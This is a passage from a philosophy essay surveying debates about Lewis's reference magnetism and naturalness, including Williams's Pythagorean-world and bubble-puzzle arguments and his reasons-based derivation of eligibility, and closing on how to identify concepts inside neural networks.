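2. For every other sentence in the enlarged language, add either the sentence or its negation, keeping the theory consistent. "Fido is Betsy" would cause a contradiction, so we add its negation. "Everything is either Fido or Betsy" would cause no contradiction, so we may add it.
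3. Sort the names into groups, putting two names together if the theory now implies that they name the same thing. In this case each name has a group to itself.
4. Let each name refer to its own group, and let "dog" apply to a group if the theory contains a sentence such as "Fido is a dog" for one of the names in it. "Dog" then applies to Fido's group but not to Betsy's.

In richer theories, the second step may introduce new claims that something exists, and these need new names. We then have to repeat the first two steps, perhaps infinitely many times.

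Both of the original sentences are true in this model, although it contains only groups of words and no dogs. The proof doesn't depend on what the objects are, so we can replace the two groups with any two objects. If we choose the numbers 0 and 1, "dog" applies to 0 but not to 1, and "Something is a dog" is true because of 0.

Williams applies this method to a whole language. Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* uses a simplified account on which an interpretation fits if it makes a community's "total theory" true. Williams takes the total theory to be all the community's platitudes, which are claims it finds too obvious to question, such as that a hard blow hurts. If these platitudes could all be true even if there were only *n* things, then they have a model whose objects are the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. In this model, "dog" applies to some of the numbers and "table" to others, and every platitude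 is true.

We can specify the content of each predicate by listing the numbers to which it applies. If *n* is 1,000 and the community has 500 predicates like "dog", the lists have at most 500,000 entries. Relations such as "is taller than" need lists of pairs, which are longer but still finite. So we can define the whole rival interpretation with some finite number of connectives, *m*. The ordinary interpretation is more eligible only if physical definitions of dogs, tables and everything else take fewer than *m* connectives in total. The rival doesn't contain the ordinary definitions, so Lewis can't reply that it consists of them plus something extra.

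### Pythagorean worlds

Williams argues that in some possible worlds, a model built from numbers would be more eligible than the ordinary interpretation. Suppose, with invented figures, that *m* is 500,000 and that the ordinary definitions have 300,000 connectives in a world where quarks are fundamental. Now imagine a second world that is the same from the quarks up, but whose quarks consist of smaller particles. Lewis would look for the perfectly natural properties at the new bottom level, so every definition that mentions quarks would now have to explain what a quark is. If this doubles the length of the ordinary definitions, they have 600,000 connectives. People in the second world accept the same platitudes, so the model built from numbers fits equally well, and it is now the more eligible of the two because it still has only 500,000 connectives.

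If one extra layer isn't enough, we can imagine more, since the ordinary definitions grow without limit as layers are added while *m* stays the same. Williams calls the resulting worlds "Pythagorean". In such a world, *m* is better than every sensible interpretation, though some third interpretation might be better still.

This is hard to accept. People in a Pythagorean world behave exactly as we do, among things that look like our dogs and tables, but their words refer to numbers because of particles far too small to affect anything they notice. Our own world might also be Pythagorean, since both totals are enormous and Williams sees no reason to think that *m* is the larger. Even if it isn't, we don't know that, because we don't know how long the definitions are or whether anything lies below quarks. Lewis wanted naturalness to give "Billy" a determinate referent, and in a Pythagorean world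 it may well do so, but the referent is a number instead of Billy.

### Does the argument work?

Williams reports in a footnote a difficulty that Timothy Bays raised at a workshop. The platitudes must be compatible with the existence of only finitely many things, but anyone who builds the model relies on arithmetic, which implies that there are infinitely many numbers. If we accept arithmetic, our own total theory seems to include too much for the model, but we can't build the model without it.

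Williams concedes that the argument may therefore fail to convince people about their own language. However, people who accept arithmetic can still apply the argument to a community that has no opinion about whether there are infinitely many things. This is enough to challenge Lewis's theory, which is supposed to work for every community. But the case that our own words refer to numbers would be much weaker.

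There may be a way to restore the argument. Williams mentions, for a different purpose, Paul Bernays's result that Henkin's construction can be carried out within arithmetic. If we can state our platitudes in elementary logic and list them by a mechanical rule, a finite arithmetical formula can pick out the infinitely many numbers to which a word applies. We would no longer need a finite list, so our belief in infinitely many numbers would not block the argument.

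Drobňák objects that Williams confuses two kinds of independence. How well the model fits the platitudes doesn't depend on what lies below the quarks, but the length of its definition might. Lewis measures length in the language of fundamental physics, and numbers are not physical particles or properties. In a footnote, Williams assumes that mathematical vocabulary is perfectly natural, or at least has a finite definition that doesn't vary from world to world.

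Drobňák thinks this makes the comparison meaningless. Suppose defining the model takes 2,000 connectives in mathematical terms and defining the ordinary interpretation takes 2,500 in physical terms. We can't conclude from these counts that the model is simpler, just as we can't tell which of two high jumpers jumped higher by comparing the number of centimetres one cleared with the number of inches the other cleared. Drobňák therefore requires that all candidates be defined in the same fundamental terms.

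If those terms are physical, we might define numbers indirectly, by their role in a theory that also mentions physical things. Drobňák compares this to defining "being stressed" by its role in biology, which mentions adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol. A physical definition of stress would have to define all three. Indirect definitions are therefore likely to be long, and the number model would need them for every word, whereas the ordinary interpretation would need them only for some. Extra layers of particles would also lengthen both sets of definitions, so adding layers would no longer give the number model an advantage.

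This reply exposes a gap in Williams's argument, but Lewis's theory is still open to the objection. Drobňák doubts that any existing account of numbers could provide the required physical definitions. Nor does a model have to consist of numbers, since Williams points out that Henkin's construction would work equally well with atoms or fish. If a world contained enough fundamental particles that short physical descriptions could tell apart, each word could stand for a list of particles, and both interpretations would have definitions in physical terms. Lewis would need to show that the definitions for such a model could never be shorter than those for the intended interpretation, and nobody has shown this.

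Lewis could instead say that the argument attacks only his simplified account. In his considered view, conventions link sentences to beliefs. Williams suggests making these links more detailed, so that people say "that square is red" only when they have a belief about that particular square and redness. This would make it hard to interpret words as being about numbers. But something would still have to determine that the belief is about the square rather than a number, and Lewis relied on naturalness for that too.

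### Natural properties above physics

In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams assumes that Lewis's physics-based measure fails and considers three ways to repair it. One is to allow perfectly natural properties wherever there are laws, causes and real similarities, including in geology, biology and ecology. If the properties that biologists use to define dogs are perfectly natural, "dog" has a fairly short definition, which stays the same length even if quarks turn out to be made of smaller particles.

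This wouldn't help much with words like "shoe" and "cruel", or with everyday verbs, since no science has vocabulary from which we could easily define them. We could add more sciences, but if we included psychology and linguistics, believing and referring would count as perfectly natural, and Lewis's theory would use the relations it was supposed to explain. Adding sciences therefore makes ordinary words easier to define but leaves the theory explaining less.

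The repair also conflicts with other parts of Lewis's philosophy. Many of his followers think that perfectly natural properties can combine freely. If being a dog were one of them, there could be an exact physical copy of a dog that was not a dog. Chalmers accepts a similar possibility for consciousness, but it is much less plausible for dogs. Species also have vague boundaries, so if being a dog were perfectly natural, the world itself might have to be vague, not just our descriptions of it. Williams worries that we would be changing our whole picture of reality to fix a problem about language.

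### Why a ranking of properties is not enough

Another repair is to drop definitions and take it as a basic fact that green is more natural than grue, or that a biological kind is more natural than a kind of artefact. This fits the examples that persuade people to believe in naturalness. But comparisons alone give us no numbers to add up, so there may be no best interpretation.

This is what happens in the example of "rock", "tree" and "human" from Williams. If we call the three interpretations A, B and C, their contents rank as follows:

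| Word | Most natural content | Second | Least natural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | A's | B's | C's |
| tree | B's | C's | A's |
| human | C's | A's | B's |

Interpretation A beats B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that elections can produce the same kind of cycle, with voters in place of words and candidates in place of interpretations.

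Lewis's original measure avoids the cycle because it assigns each content a number, which is lower for more natural contents. Suppose A's contents have degrees of 10 for "rock", 60 for "tree" and 20 for "human". B's have degrees of 20, 10 and 25, and C's have 30, 20 and 10. The totals are 90 for A, 55 for B and 60 for C, so B is the most natural overall. If the degree of A's content for "tree" were 21 instead of 60, every row of the table would stay the same, but A would have the lowest total, 51. The rankings alone therefore don't determine which of the three is most natural overall.

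It may be impossible to find a better rule for combining the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. These include that an option must win if everyone prefers it, and that no single voter may decide every outcome. Williams finds the corresponding conditions for words plausible but is unsure whether Arrow's other conditions apply. In an addendum, Williams notes that Hansen and Morreau have since argued that a version of the theorem causes problems for combining the rankings.

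We could avoid all this by treating numerical degrees of naturalness as basic facts, but we would then lose Lewis's explanation of the numbers as lengths of definitions. It is also much harder to believe that every property has an unexplained number than that green is more natural than grue.

### Could we measure eligibility in English?

The last repair keeps the definitions and the sums, but measures the length of definitions in English or another everyday language instead of the language of physics. "Dog", "shoe" and "green" would then be single words, while "grue" would need a long phrase. The measure would also stay the same however many particles lay beneath the quarks.

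Williams uses the French word "vert" to show how this could go wrong. Suppose French speakers apply it roughly as English speakers apply "green", but extend it slightly further towards blue. "Vert" then plausibly stands for a slightly bluer property. But English has a single word for green and none for this other property, so the measure biases the interpretation of "vert" towards green. If French were the standard instead, the measure would bias the interpretation of "green" towards the bluer property.

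English is also too flexible. If "that" can refer to a twisted content, the content has a one-word definition and the permutation problem returns. In other cases English has too few words. Lewis's measure could at least favour rest mass as the meaning of Newton's "mass", but if the only relevant English word is "mass", we can't learn whether Newton's word means rest mass.

It is also arbitrary to base a general theory of reference on English rather than Mandarin, or on today's English rather than some other possible version. The resulting account of eligibility does little more than list the properties that English has words for, such as being a shoe, being string and being sealing wax, and call them highly eligible. Williams compares this to the philosopher Hartry Field's example of valence, a measure of how atoms combine. Valence explains facts about chemistry, so an account that merely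 listed each element's valence would be unsatisfactory.

Whether a list is equally bad here depends on whether reference explains anything. Williams points out that perhaps only the truth conditions of whole sentences do. If so, a list might be a harmless way to divide the meanings of sentences among their words. But this would give up much of what Lewis wanted, a real difference between referring to Billy and referring to the Taj Mahal.

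The problem is worse for speakers unlike us. Williams imagines the Ectoplasmians, who live in surroundings whose most important features have no English names. They could presumably talk about these features, but a measure based on English would treat the features as unnatural and might favour something we happen to talk about. A neural network that sorts its inputs by features people have no words for would raise the same problem. Williams thinks we could refine English to avoid several of the objections, but the choice of language would remain arbitrary.

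### Can one ranking do everything?

Lewis's approach is appealing partly because he already used naturalness for other purposes. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, list eleven claims he makes about it. For example, natural properties make things similar, allow simple statements of the laws of nature, have short definitions, and are easy to refer to. Dorr and Hawthorne ask whether any one ranking of properties could make all these claims true. They give many reasons for doubt without endorsing them.

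Mass is one of their examples. Exact duplicates must have the same mass, so having a mass of exactly 4.183748 grams might seem perfectly natural. But an object with this property can be almost exactly like one with a very slightly different mass, so the property does little to make things dissimilar. It is also hard to refer to. People may have fixed the meaning of "kilogram" with a platinum bar. If that bar had been very slightly heavier, all their words for exact masses would have stood for different properties.

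A defender of Lewis can reply that exact masses are hard to refer to because each has so many equally natural neighbours. On this view, how easily we can refer to a property depends on how much more natural it is than its competitors. Dorr and Hawthorne consider this reply and think it is in the spirit of Lewis's theory.

Negation is a harder case for Lewis's measure. The definition of not being an electron is only one symbol longer than that of being an electron, and anyone who can refer to one property can easily refer to the other. The two are therefore almost equally natural if we rank properties by length of definition or by ease of reference. But a ranking by similarity would put them far apart, because things that are not electrons include neutrinos, spoons and battles, which have very little in common.

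This suggests that the length of a definition does not reliably measure real similarity. If the best ranking for interpretation differs from the best one for similarity or laws, Lewis can't defend his theory of content just by pointing out that science needs natural properties. He would have to show that interpretation needs the same ones. Weatherson gave a related reason for separating metaphysical from epistemic naturalness, although Dorr and Hawthorne think his examples rely on too simple a notion of what we can generalise about.

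### Does naturalness act from outside?

Lewis wanted naturalness to constrain reference whether or not speakers know or care about it, so he denied that the constraint was "just more theory" for Putnam to reinterpret. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, agrees that writing down a constraint doesn't make it part of the speakers' theory.

But Chalmers doubts that naturalness works this way. "Gold" seems to be a good example of reference magnetism, because it refers to the chemical element and not to anything that is either the element or fool's gold. But when speakers learn the relevant chemistry, they themselves judge that fool's gold isn't gold, which suggests that they were already using the word for a natural kind. Naturalness also seems to matter less for "weight" than for "mass", and less still for "Canberra", as we would expect if its influence depended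 on what speakers intend. If it applied equally to all words, "weight" might have ended up meaning mass.

One test of the stronger view is whether naturalness could override the judgments of speakers who know all the relevant facts and have thought carefully about them. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, even though everyone who has looked at the map agrees that the borders are irregular. Chalmers finds this absurd and sees no evidence for it, since the usual evidence for reference magnetism comes from those same judgments. But if naturalness never overrides them, most of its influence could come from speakers' own ideas about what they are referring to.

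Perhaps naturalness only breaks ties between interpretations that fit those ideas equally well. This would be a problem for Lewis's reply to Putnam. As Schwarz emphasises in *Lewis on magnetism*, Putnam claimed that our total theory could not be false, so the constraint has to make some of the sentences we accept false. A tie-breaker can't do this on its own, because it only chooses among interpretations that make the theory true.

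Chalmers avoids the difficulty by adding other constraints. He suggests that consciousness may fix the content of some basic concepts, and that patterns of inference may fix the content of logical and mathematical ones. Naturalness might still help when speakers' dispositions don't cover a case or are irrational. For example, it could explain why someone who has only added small numbers means addition rather than quaddition. I find this limited role for naturalness more plausible than the one Lewis gives it, but Chalmers's proposal makes the theory of interpretation depend on an account of consciousness that he leaves open.

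Even a limited role for naturalness needs an explanation. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, asks why people should be more likely to refer to a property because of its place in fundamental physics. The ancient Romans knew nothing about charge or quarks, but on Lewis's view the meanings of their words depended partly on how long a definition each candidate meaning would need in such terms.

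Williams imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy measures eligibility in Lewis's language of perfectly natural properties. Cate does the same in a language where each predicate stands for the twisted image of a natural property. Her measure can therefore favour twisted interpretations for the same reason that Sandy's favours ordinary ones. Sandy could reply that her theory gives the right answers about what words refer to and needs no further justification. This may be a good reason to prefer her theory, but it doesn't explain why physics should have anything to do with reference. Williams argues that the choice of measure may ultimately be a convention, although one convention may be objectively the best.

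## Can the constraint be derived from what it is to be reasonable?

Sensible Sandy couldn't explain why the structure of physics should affect what people refer to. In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams's explanation starts instead from the claim that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes the agent most reasonable. On this view, natural properties attract reference only to the extent that good reasons depend on them, so eligibility follows from charity and doesn't need a separate score.

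Williams builds the theory in three layers, beginning with perception and action. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms, and the thermostat works properly only if each shape of the strip corresponds to a particular temperature. So each shape has the function of being produced by a particular temperature, and it represents that temperature. Perceptual states get their contents in roughly the same way, and intentions to move get theirs from the movements they have the function of causing.

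Beliefs need a different treatment, because a person can believe something false without anything in them malfunctioning. Suppose Sally believes, on good evidence, that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, and then it falls. Williams therefore takes as given what Sally perceives and what she is disposed to do, and asks which beliefs and desires would make her most rational. The last layer is language, which gets its content from thought through conventions, as Lewis held.

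The answer depends on what "rational" means. Structural rationality means having consistent attitudes. On the Bayesian version, Sally's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, she updates them on new evidence in the standard way, and she chooses whatever has the highest expected value. These rules apply whatever her beliefs and desires are about, so she could follow them and still care about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, or conclude from an ordinary morning that the world will explode tomorrow. Substantive rationality excludes such attitudes because it means responding to good reasons, and there are no good reasons for these.

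### The bubble puzzle

Lewis's swap of peace and fire in a distant country suggested that structural rationality isn't enough. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops this suggestion into a general argument, the "bubble puzzle".

Karl sees a box of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them. The obvious interpretation is that he wants to be rich in a world like ours and thinks hitting the seesaw will make him rich. On a deviant interpretation, he believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in that kind of world. Hitting the seesaw is equally rational on both interpretations.

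To generalise this, let Karl's bubble be the part of the world that is enough to fix what he perceives and does throughout his life. We can sort possible worlds into cells, so that two worlds with the same bubble share a cell. Anything Karl could learn directly by perception, or bring about directly by acting, is then true throughout a cell or false throughout it. The expected value of an action *A* is

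*v*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *A*) × *v*(*c*),

where the sum runs over the cells *c* in which Karl does *A*. Only the probability and value of whole cells appear in the formula. New evidence doesn't help, because it eliminates whole cells and leaves the proportions within the others unchanged.

An interpreter can therefore rearrange Karl's attitudes inside each cell without affecting any choice he would make. One option is to swap the probability and value assigned to our world with those assigned to a world that has the same bubble and nothing outside it. Another is to move all the probability in the cell to that bubble-only world and give it the cell's average value. The puzzle arises whatever the size of the bubble, which depends on one's theory of perception. The bubble is enormous if Karl perceives the stars themselves, but hardly extends beyond him if he perceives only patterns of colour.

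The argument has a loophole, which Williams found in Lewis's own version. The formula belongs to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good things probably are given that one performs it. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which first asks how likely each causal background is and then what the action would lead to against each. In an example from Williams, a politician can announce progressive taxation or not, and there may be hellfire outside the bubble. (The probabilities here are slightly adjusted so that they add up to 1.)

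| World | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside, announces | 0.01 | −100 |
| Hellfire outside, does not announce | 0.01 | −100 |
| Normal outside, announces | 0.49 | 10 |
| Normal outside, does not announce | 0.49 | 0 |

On both theories, announcing is worth 0.02 × −100 + 0.98 × 10 = 7.8. Lewis's method swaps the figures in the first and third rows. The evidential value stays at 7.8, but the two backgrounds now have a probability of 0.5 each, so the causal value drops to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −100 = −45. The causal value of not announcing also drops, from −2 to −50, so the politician should still announce, but the advantage shrinks from 9.8 to 5. If announcing were worth 7 less, the swap would change which choice was rational, and an interpreter could tell the two psychologies apart.

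Williams removes the loophole by swapping the complete backgrounds, so that the first row changes places with the third and the second with the fourth. On the causal theory, announcing is then worth 7.8 again and not announcing is worth −2. The politician is now 98% sure that there is hellfire over the horizon and is quite content with that, but this violates no requirement of structural rationality.

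Chalmers thinks that his proposal about perception would solve this puzzle too. If Sally's thought inherits from her perception the concept of being a metre apart, she can combine it with other concepts to think about an object 200 metres away, beyond anything she perceives. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that the functions of perceptual states don't determine which relation a part of the state stands for. Let *S* be a spatial relation, and let *S*\* hold between the images of two things under some permutation exactly when *S* holds between the things themselves. Any event in which some pair stands in *S* is also an event in which some pair stands in *S*\*. A state that has the function of responding to one therefore has the function of responding to the other, so the permutation argument applies to perception too. Williams allows that a richer theory of perception might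 avoid this, but he chooses to keep the theory thin and rely on substantive rationality instead.

Chalmers also doubts that induction and morality play any part in fixing content. His evidence is that we can easily imagine people who are amoral or who never learn from experience, whereas it is hard to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Williams's theory allows for unreasonable people. It implies only that no rival to the correct interpretation makes them more reasonable overall, and this could be true of someone who learns nothing from experience.

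### From reasons to reference magnets

Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, uses this theory to derive a version of Lewis's constraint, with help from earlier work by Pautz and Weatherson. Suppose that an agent has a concept G and we don't yet know what it denotes. The derivation goes as follows:

1. The correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which the agent responds best to good reasons.
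2. The agent has searched systematically, found 500 emeralds, judged each of them to be G, and concluded that all emeralds are G.
3. These observations give the agent reason to believe that all emeralds are green, but no reason to believe that all emeralds are grue.
4. Other things being equal, then, G denotes green.
5. The more natural a property is, the more reason there is to generalise from observed cases of it.
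6. Other things being equal, then, a concept that someone uses in induction denotes the more natural of two candidates.

The agent reasons in the same formal pattern whether G denotes green or grue, so an interpreter can't use structural rationality to choose between them. Step 3 distinguishes them, and it must hold whatever else the agent believes. Otherwise, an interpreter could attribute to the agent strange background beliefs that make it reasonable to project grue.

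The first four steps show, without using the notion of naturalness, that projectable properties are reference magnets. Step 5 then connects projectability with naturalness. Williams calls this step contentious, and Weatherson's example of the electron, a natural property that we may have little reason to generalise about, counts against it. Someone who rejects step 5 can still accept that G denotes green.

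Step 3 is also open to dispute. A subjective Bayesian, who accepts any consistent set of starting probabilities, will say that people who project grue are no less reasonable than the rest of us. On that view, the derivation fails and can't be used to exclude grue. Williams assumes that Goodman's puzzle has a solution and shows that the solution would carry over to reference.

This gives Sandy a better answer than she had. Her measure of eligibility is relevant to reference because it tracks what people have reason to believe, whereas Crazy Cate's measure doesn't. But the answer relies on facts about good reasons, which Williams takes as a basic ingredient of the theory. Chalmers objects that explaining the mind in natural terms would then also require explaining rationality in natural terms, which would be a huge task.

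In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams makes the same kind of argument about explanation. We use general concepts to form hypotheses that explain what we observe. The twisted interpretations from the permutation argument assign these concepts bizarre properties, which aren't fit to explain anything. Someone who believed hypotheses about such properties would be responding badly to the evidence. Under these interpretations, we are therefore less reasonable than under the ordinary one, even though just as many of our beliefs are true.

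### A pull that depends on the concept's role

On the popular version of Lewis's theory, naturalness counts in favour of an interpretation of any concept, however people use it. Williams's derivation applies only to concepts that people use in induction or explanation. A philosopher who has the concept of grue never generalises with it. If we interpreted the concept as denoting green, the philosopher would be unreasonable for refusing to generalise. Williams's derivation therefore gives no reason to interpret the concept as green, and favours grue instead. Lewis could get the same result only by saying that use outweighs naturalness in this case.

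This helps explain why naturalness seems to matter less for "Canberra" than for "gold". People expect one sample of gold to behave like the next, but using a city's name involves no comparable expectation.

The philosopher Mark van Roojen had already proposed that eligibility varies with the discipline, so that one property is more eligible in physics and another in biology. Schroeter and Schroeter pointed out that saying someone is doing biology already says something about what they are thinking about, so a theory that aims to explain thought can't begin there. Williams understands a concept's role as a pattern in the causes and effects of using the concept, which we can describe without knowing what the concept denotes.

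But the narrower constraint covers fewer cases. Pautz (2021) asks how it applies to "plus" and "game". Lewis relied on naturalness to favour addition over Kripke's quaddition as the meaning of "plus", but Sally doesn't use "plus" to explain her observations, so it is unclear how Williams's derivation would apply. For arithmetic, Williams would start from the idea that two collections have the same number when their members pair off exactly, then use logic to define the operations. He has no special account of "game", "cat" or "carburettor". He thinks they denote whatever makes the thinker most reasonable overall, and suspects that no neater account is available for much of human thought.

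### Dickie's demon

The philosopher Imogen Dickie objects that Williams's account secures reference only in worlds where the evidence isn't misleading. She imagines a world in which Sally sees one red ball after another turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. In fact a demon is hitting them on a whim. Colour explains nothing in this world, so redness explains no more than a contrived substitute would, and it seems that Sally is no more reasonable if her concept denotes redness than if it denotes the substitute. If the demon can do the same for all her other general concepts, Williams loses his reason for saying that she refers determinately to anything. Yet Sally is watching a particular ball, and surely she can think about it.

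Williams replies that Sally's hypothesis is false but still a good explanation of what she has seen. She reasoned well from biased data. A good explanation has to predict the data, be as simple as possible, and use properties that are fit to explain, but it doesn't have to be true. A hypothesis about a twisted property would be a bad explanation in the demon's world, just as it is in ours.

The reply assumes that redness is fit to explain even where it explains nothing. Dickie could say that fitness varies from world to world and redness lacks it in the demon's world. Williams finds Alvin Plantinga's view of justification attractive, and admits that it seems at first to support her. On that view, a belief is justified if it comes from a properly working faculty that aims at truth and reliably reaches it in normal circumstances. A habit of explaining things by their colour is not reliable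 in the demon's world. Williams answers that the demon's world isn't normal, even for its inhabitants, because in a normal world every property that is fit to explain does explain something.

The reply depends mainly on this definition of a normal world, which Williams adopts to protect the judgment that Sally's belief is justified. That judgment is plausible, since anyone with her evidence would draw the same conclusion. But the reply gives Dickie no independent reason to accept the definition, and Williams says that it deals only with this case. There could be other cases in which a person's reasons fail but reference survives.

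### Does naturalness make a concept better?

A different objection applies to step 5, the link between naturalness and projectability. In *Conceptual Evaluation*, Pérez Carballo argues against the popular view that one concept is better than another for inquiry *because* it stands for a more natural property.

Some of his examples compare concepts by the length of their definitions. If creatures with very different bodies can feel pain, a physical definition of pain has to list the possibilities. "Pain in carbon-based creatures" has a shorter definition, but that doesn't make it the better concept. Likewise, "methane" has a shorter definition than "saturated hydrocarbon" but is much less useful. A defender of naturalness could respond by measuring naturalness another way.

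Finding a measure that explains why concepts succeed in very different fields is harder. "Metal" is useful because free electrons cause conductivity, malleability and a shiny surface to occur together, so what we learn about one metal often holds for others. Mathematicians call a two-player game without draws "determined" if one of the players has a winning strategy. Sets of real numbers correspond to games of this kind, and the concept has connected branches of set theory that had seemed unrelated. It also seems to support induction from the sets that mathematicians have defined to all definable sets. But no causal mechanism makes the properties of these sets occur together. If both concepts are good because they stand for natural properties, naturalness must work in two quite different ways, and Pérez Carballo knows of no account of the mathematical one.

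He also argues that good concepts help to explain what most needs explaining, which depends on what we know. If three strangers win the three prizes in a raffle, there is little to explain, but if three sisters win them, we want to know how it happened. Naturalness, as Lewis conceived it, does not depend on what anyone knows.

Pérez Carballo doesn't regard these arguments as decisive, and much of Williams's derivation survives them. Step 5 is only the claim that more natural properties are more projectable, which could be true even if naturalness isn't what makes them projectable. But suppose causal mechanisms make "metal" projectable and something else makes "determined" projectable. Projectability would then be the real source of the magnetism, and naturalness would at best be a rough guide to projectability.

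### Wrongness as a magnet

If the reasons relevant to a concept's role are what pull it toward a property, then properties that have nothing to do with physics can also be reference magnets. Williams's main example is moral wrongness.

The inhabitants of Utilitas blame people for failing to produce as much pleasure as they could, while those of Kantopia blame people for acting in ways they couldn't will as a general law. Each community has a concept W such that judging an act to be W makes people blame whoever did it, unless there is an excuse, and judging it not to be W stops them. If someone from Kantopia says that it is W to kill one innocent person to save many, and someone from Utilitas denies it, many philosophers think that the two really disagree. If they do, W must denote the same property in both communities, even though the communities apply it to different acts.

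Williams assumes, for the sake of example, that the Kantians are right about what wrongness is. Sally judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was W and blames him for it, but she judges that his tactical voting was not W and doesn't blame him for that. The question is which interpretation of W makes her most reasonable.

If W means failing to maximise pleasure, Sally's response to the cheating is unreasonable, because on the Kantian assumption such a failure is not a good reason to blame anyone. If W means something narrower than wrongness, such as deceiving people out of self-interest, it makes sense for her to blame Harry for the cheating. But her response to the voting does not make sense, because an act can be free of selfish deception and still be wrong in some other way. Both responses make sense if W means wrongness.

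This holds even if Sally is a convinced utilitarian. She then infers from the loss of pleasure that the act was wrong, and blames Harry because it was wrong. Her moral theory is mistaken, but she may have arrived at it sensibly, and the step from wrongness to blame is still reasonable. Readers who reject the Kantian assumption can substitute their own moral theory and run the same argument.

Dunaway and McPherson tried to explain the agreement in reference by naturalness alone. They counted the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural and included moral theory among the sciences. Wrongness would then be natural enough to outweigh the way people in Utilitas use their word. Williams replies with a community of egoists, who link W to blame but think that an act is W if it fails to serve the agent's own interests. Maximising self-interest may well be a basic property in economics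 or psychology. If so, it is as natural as wrongness, and interpreting W in terms of it makes more of the egoists' opinions true. An account based only on use and naturalness therefore implies that the egoists are talking about imprudence and don't disagree with anyone about morality.

Changing the list of natural properties won't help. As long as the list contains some property of actions other than wrongness, we can imagine a community that mistakes that property for wrongness. Only the link to blame distinguishes wrongness from self-interest and pleasure. Projectability doesn't, since we can generalise about them as easily as about wrongness.

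Williams accepts that the argument has limits. He imagines Suzy, who judges an act to be W directly from a loss of pleasure, as though this link were part of the concept. No interpretation makes sense both of how she forms these judgments and of how they lead her to blame people, so her concept does not determinately denote wrongness. The argument also relies on moral premises that are as disputable as step 3 in the case of induction. Philosophers who think that Utilitas and Kantopia are talking past each other can treat it as an argument against Williams's whole theory.

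### Minds unlike ours

Two further parts of the theory matter for interpreting minds that differ from human ones. The first is how it measures simplicity. Like Lewis, Williams holds that the correct theory of a public language is the simplest one that fits the speakers' conventions. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, explains that Lewis measured a theory's length in the language of fundamental physics, while Williams measures it in the basic terms of the speaker's own language of thought, a system of inner symbols that combine like words.

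This avoids several of the problems with measuring eligibility in physics or in English. If a speaker has a basic inner symbol for shoes, "shoe" gets a short entry in the theory, and the entry stays short however many layers of particles lie beneath the quarks. French speakers' use of "vert" is no longer judged by an English standard. The Ectoplasmians can talk about the features of their surroundings that matter to them, provided they can think about those features in simple terms. The measure presupposes that the inner symbols already have contents, which is why Williams needs the argument from reasons first. Pautz points out that a creature might speak a public language without having a language of thought, and the theory would then provide no measure of simplicity.

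The second part concerns the thinker's internal structure. Williams originally held that a creature has beliefs only if each of its core beliefs corresponds to a separate inner state. Williams wanted to exclude Blockhead, an imaginary robot that behaves just like a person but finds every response in a gigantic look-up table. Blockhead has the same dispositions as a person, so if only dispositions counted, it would have a person's beliefs.

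Pautz argues that the requirement excludes too much. He imagines an early human, *Homo habilis*, who has a separate brain state for each belief, and a twin with the same experiences and dispositions. The twin's behaviour comes from a connectionist network, in which many simple units work together and no belief has its own separate state. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, he surely believes that something red and round is there. If you switched between the two kinds of brain every hour, you would notice no difference, but the requirement implies that you would have beliefs only half the time, which is hard to accept.

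Williams concedes the point and drops the requirement. He doesn't concede that every such twin has beliefs, because a network could implement a look-up table, and a creature that ran on one would still be "as dumb as a toaster". In the revised theory, each kind of thinker has its own space of possible interpretations. If a creature thinks in something like sentences, an interpretation assigns contents to the word-like parts of its inner states. If it thinks in something like maps, the interpretation has to suit maps. The correct interpretation is the most rationalising one in the most detailed space that suits the creature. Every such interpretation also settles what the creature as a whole believes and desires, so we can still compare creatures that think in different ways.

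Williams says that this still excludes Blockhead, because no detailed interpretation of a person could also be an interpretation of a look-up table. That may not be enough, because an interpretation can also assign beliefs directly to a whole creature at a time, as Pautz's connectionist twin seems to require. If the same kind of interpretation is available for Blockhead, it could give Blockhead all of a person's beliefs. Williams needs a principle for which space applies to which structures, and the revised theory doesn't yet include one.

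Williams intends the framework to cover octopuses, aliens, groups and future general AI, none of which need think in sentences. However, the derivations about green and wrongness use premises about what it is reasonable for humans to believe and feel. Williams notes that similar predictions about an alien mind would require an account of its psychological structure and of what is rational for that kind of mind. We could do without such an account if we had a general theory of rationality that assumed nothing about the thinker, but "we don't have [one] ready to hand". Until we know which properties an alien has reason to project, we can't use the derivation to work out what its concepts denote.

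## Do a network's internals settle which concepts it has?

To work out what an unfamiliar mind's concepts denote, Williams needs to know how that mind is organised. Researchers studying a neural network still have to establish which internal states are the vehicles of representation and what content each one has, even though they can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and repeat any experiment exactly.

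Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives an example in which we know which unit we are interpreting but may be wrong about what it detects. A network that learned to recognise airfields and hangars contained a unit that seemed to detect aeroplanes. We can see which parts of a picture activate the unit most, but where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which is in the same part of the picture. Räz connects this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate.

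Often a representation's vehicle is in doubt as well as its content, and then it is hard to make progress on the content. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take a state's content to depend on its causes and effects. We can't ask about these until we have divided the network into states. If we may divide it however we like, we will probably find far too many representations.

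### One network, two descriptions

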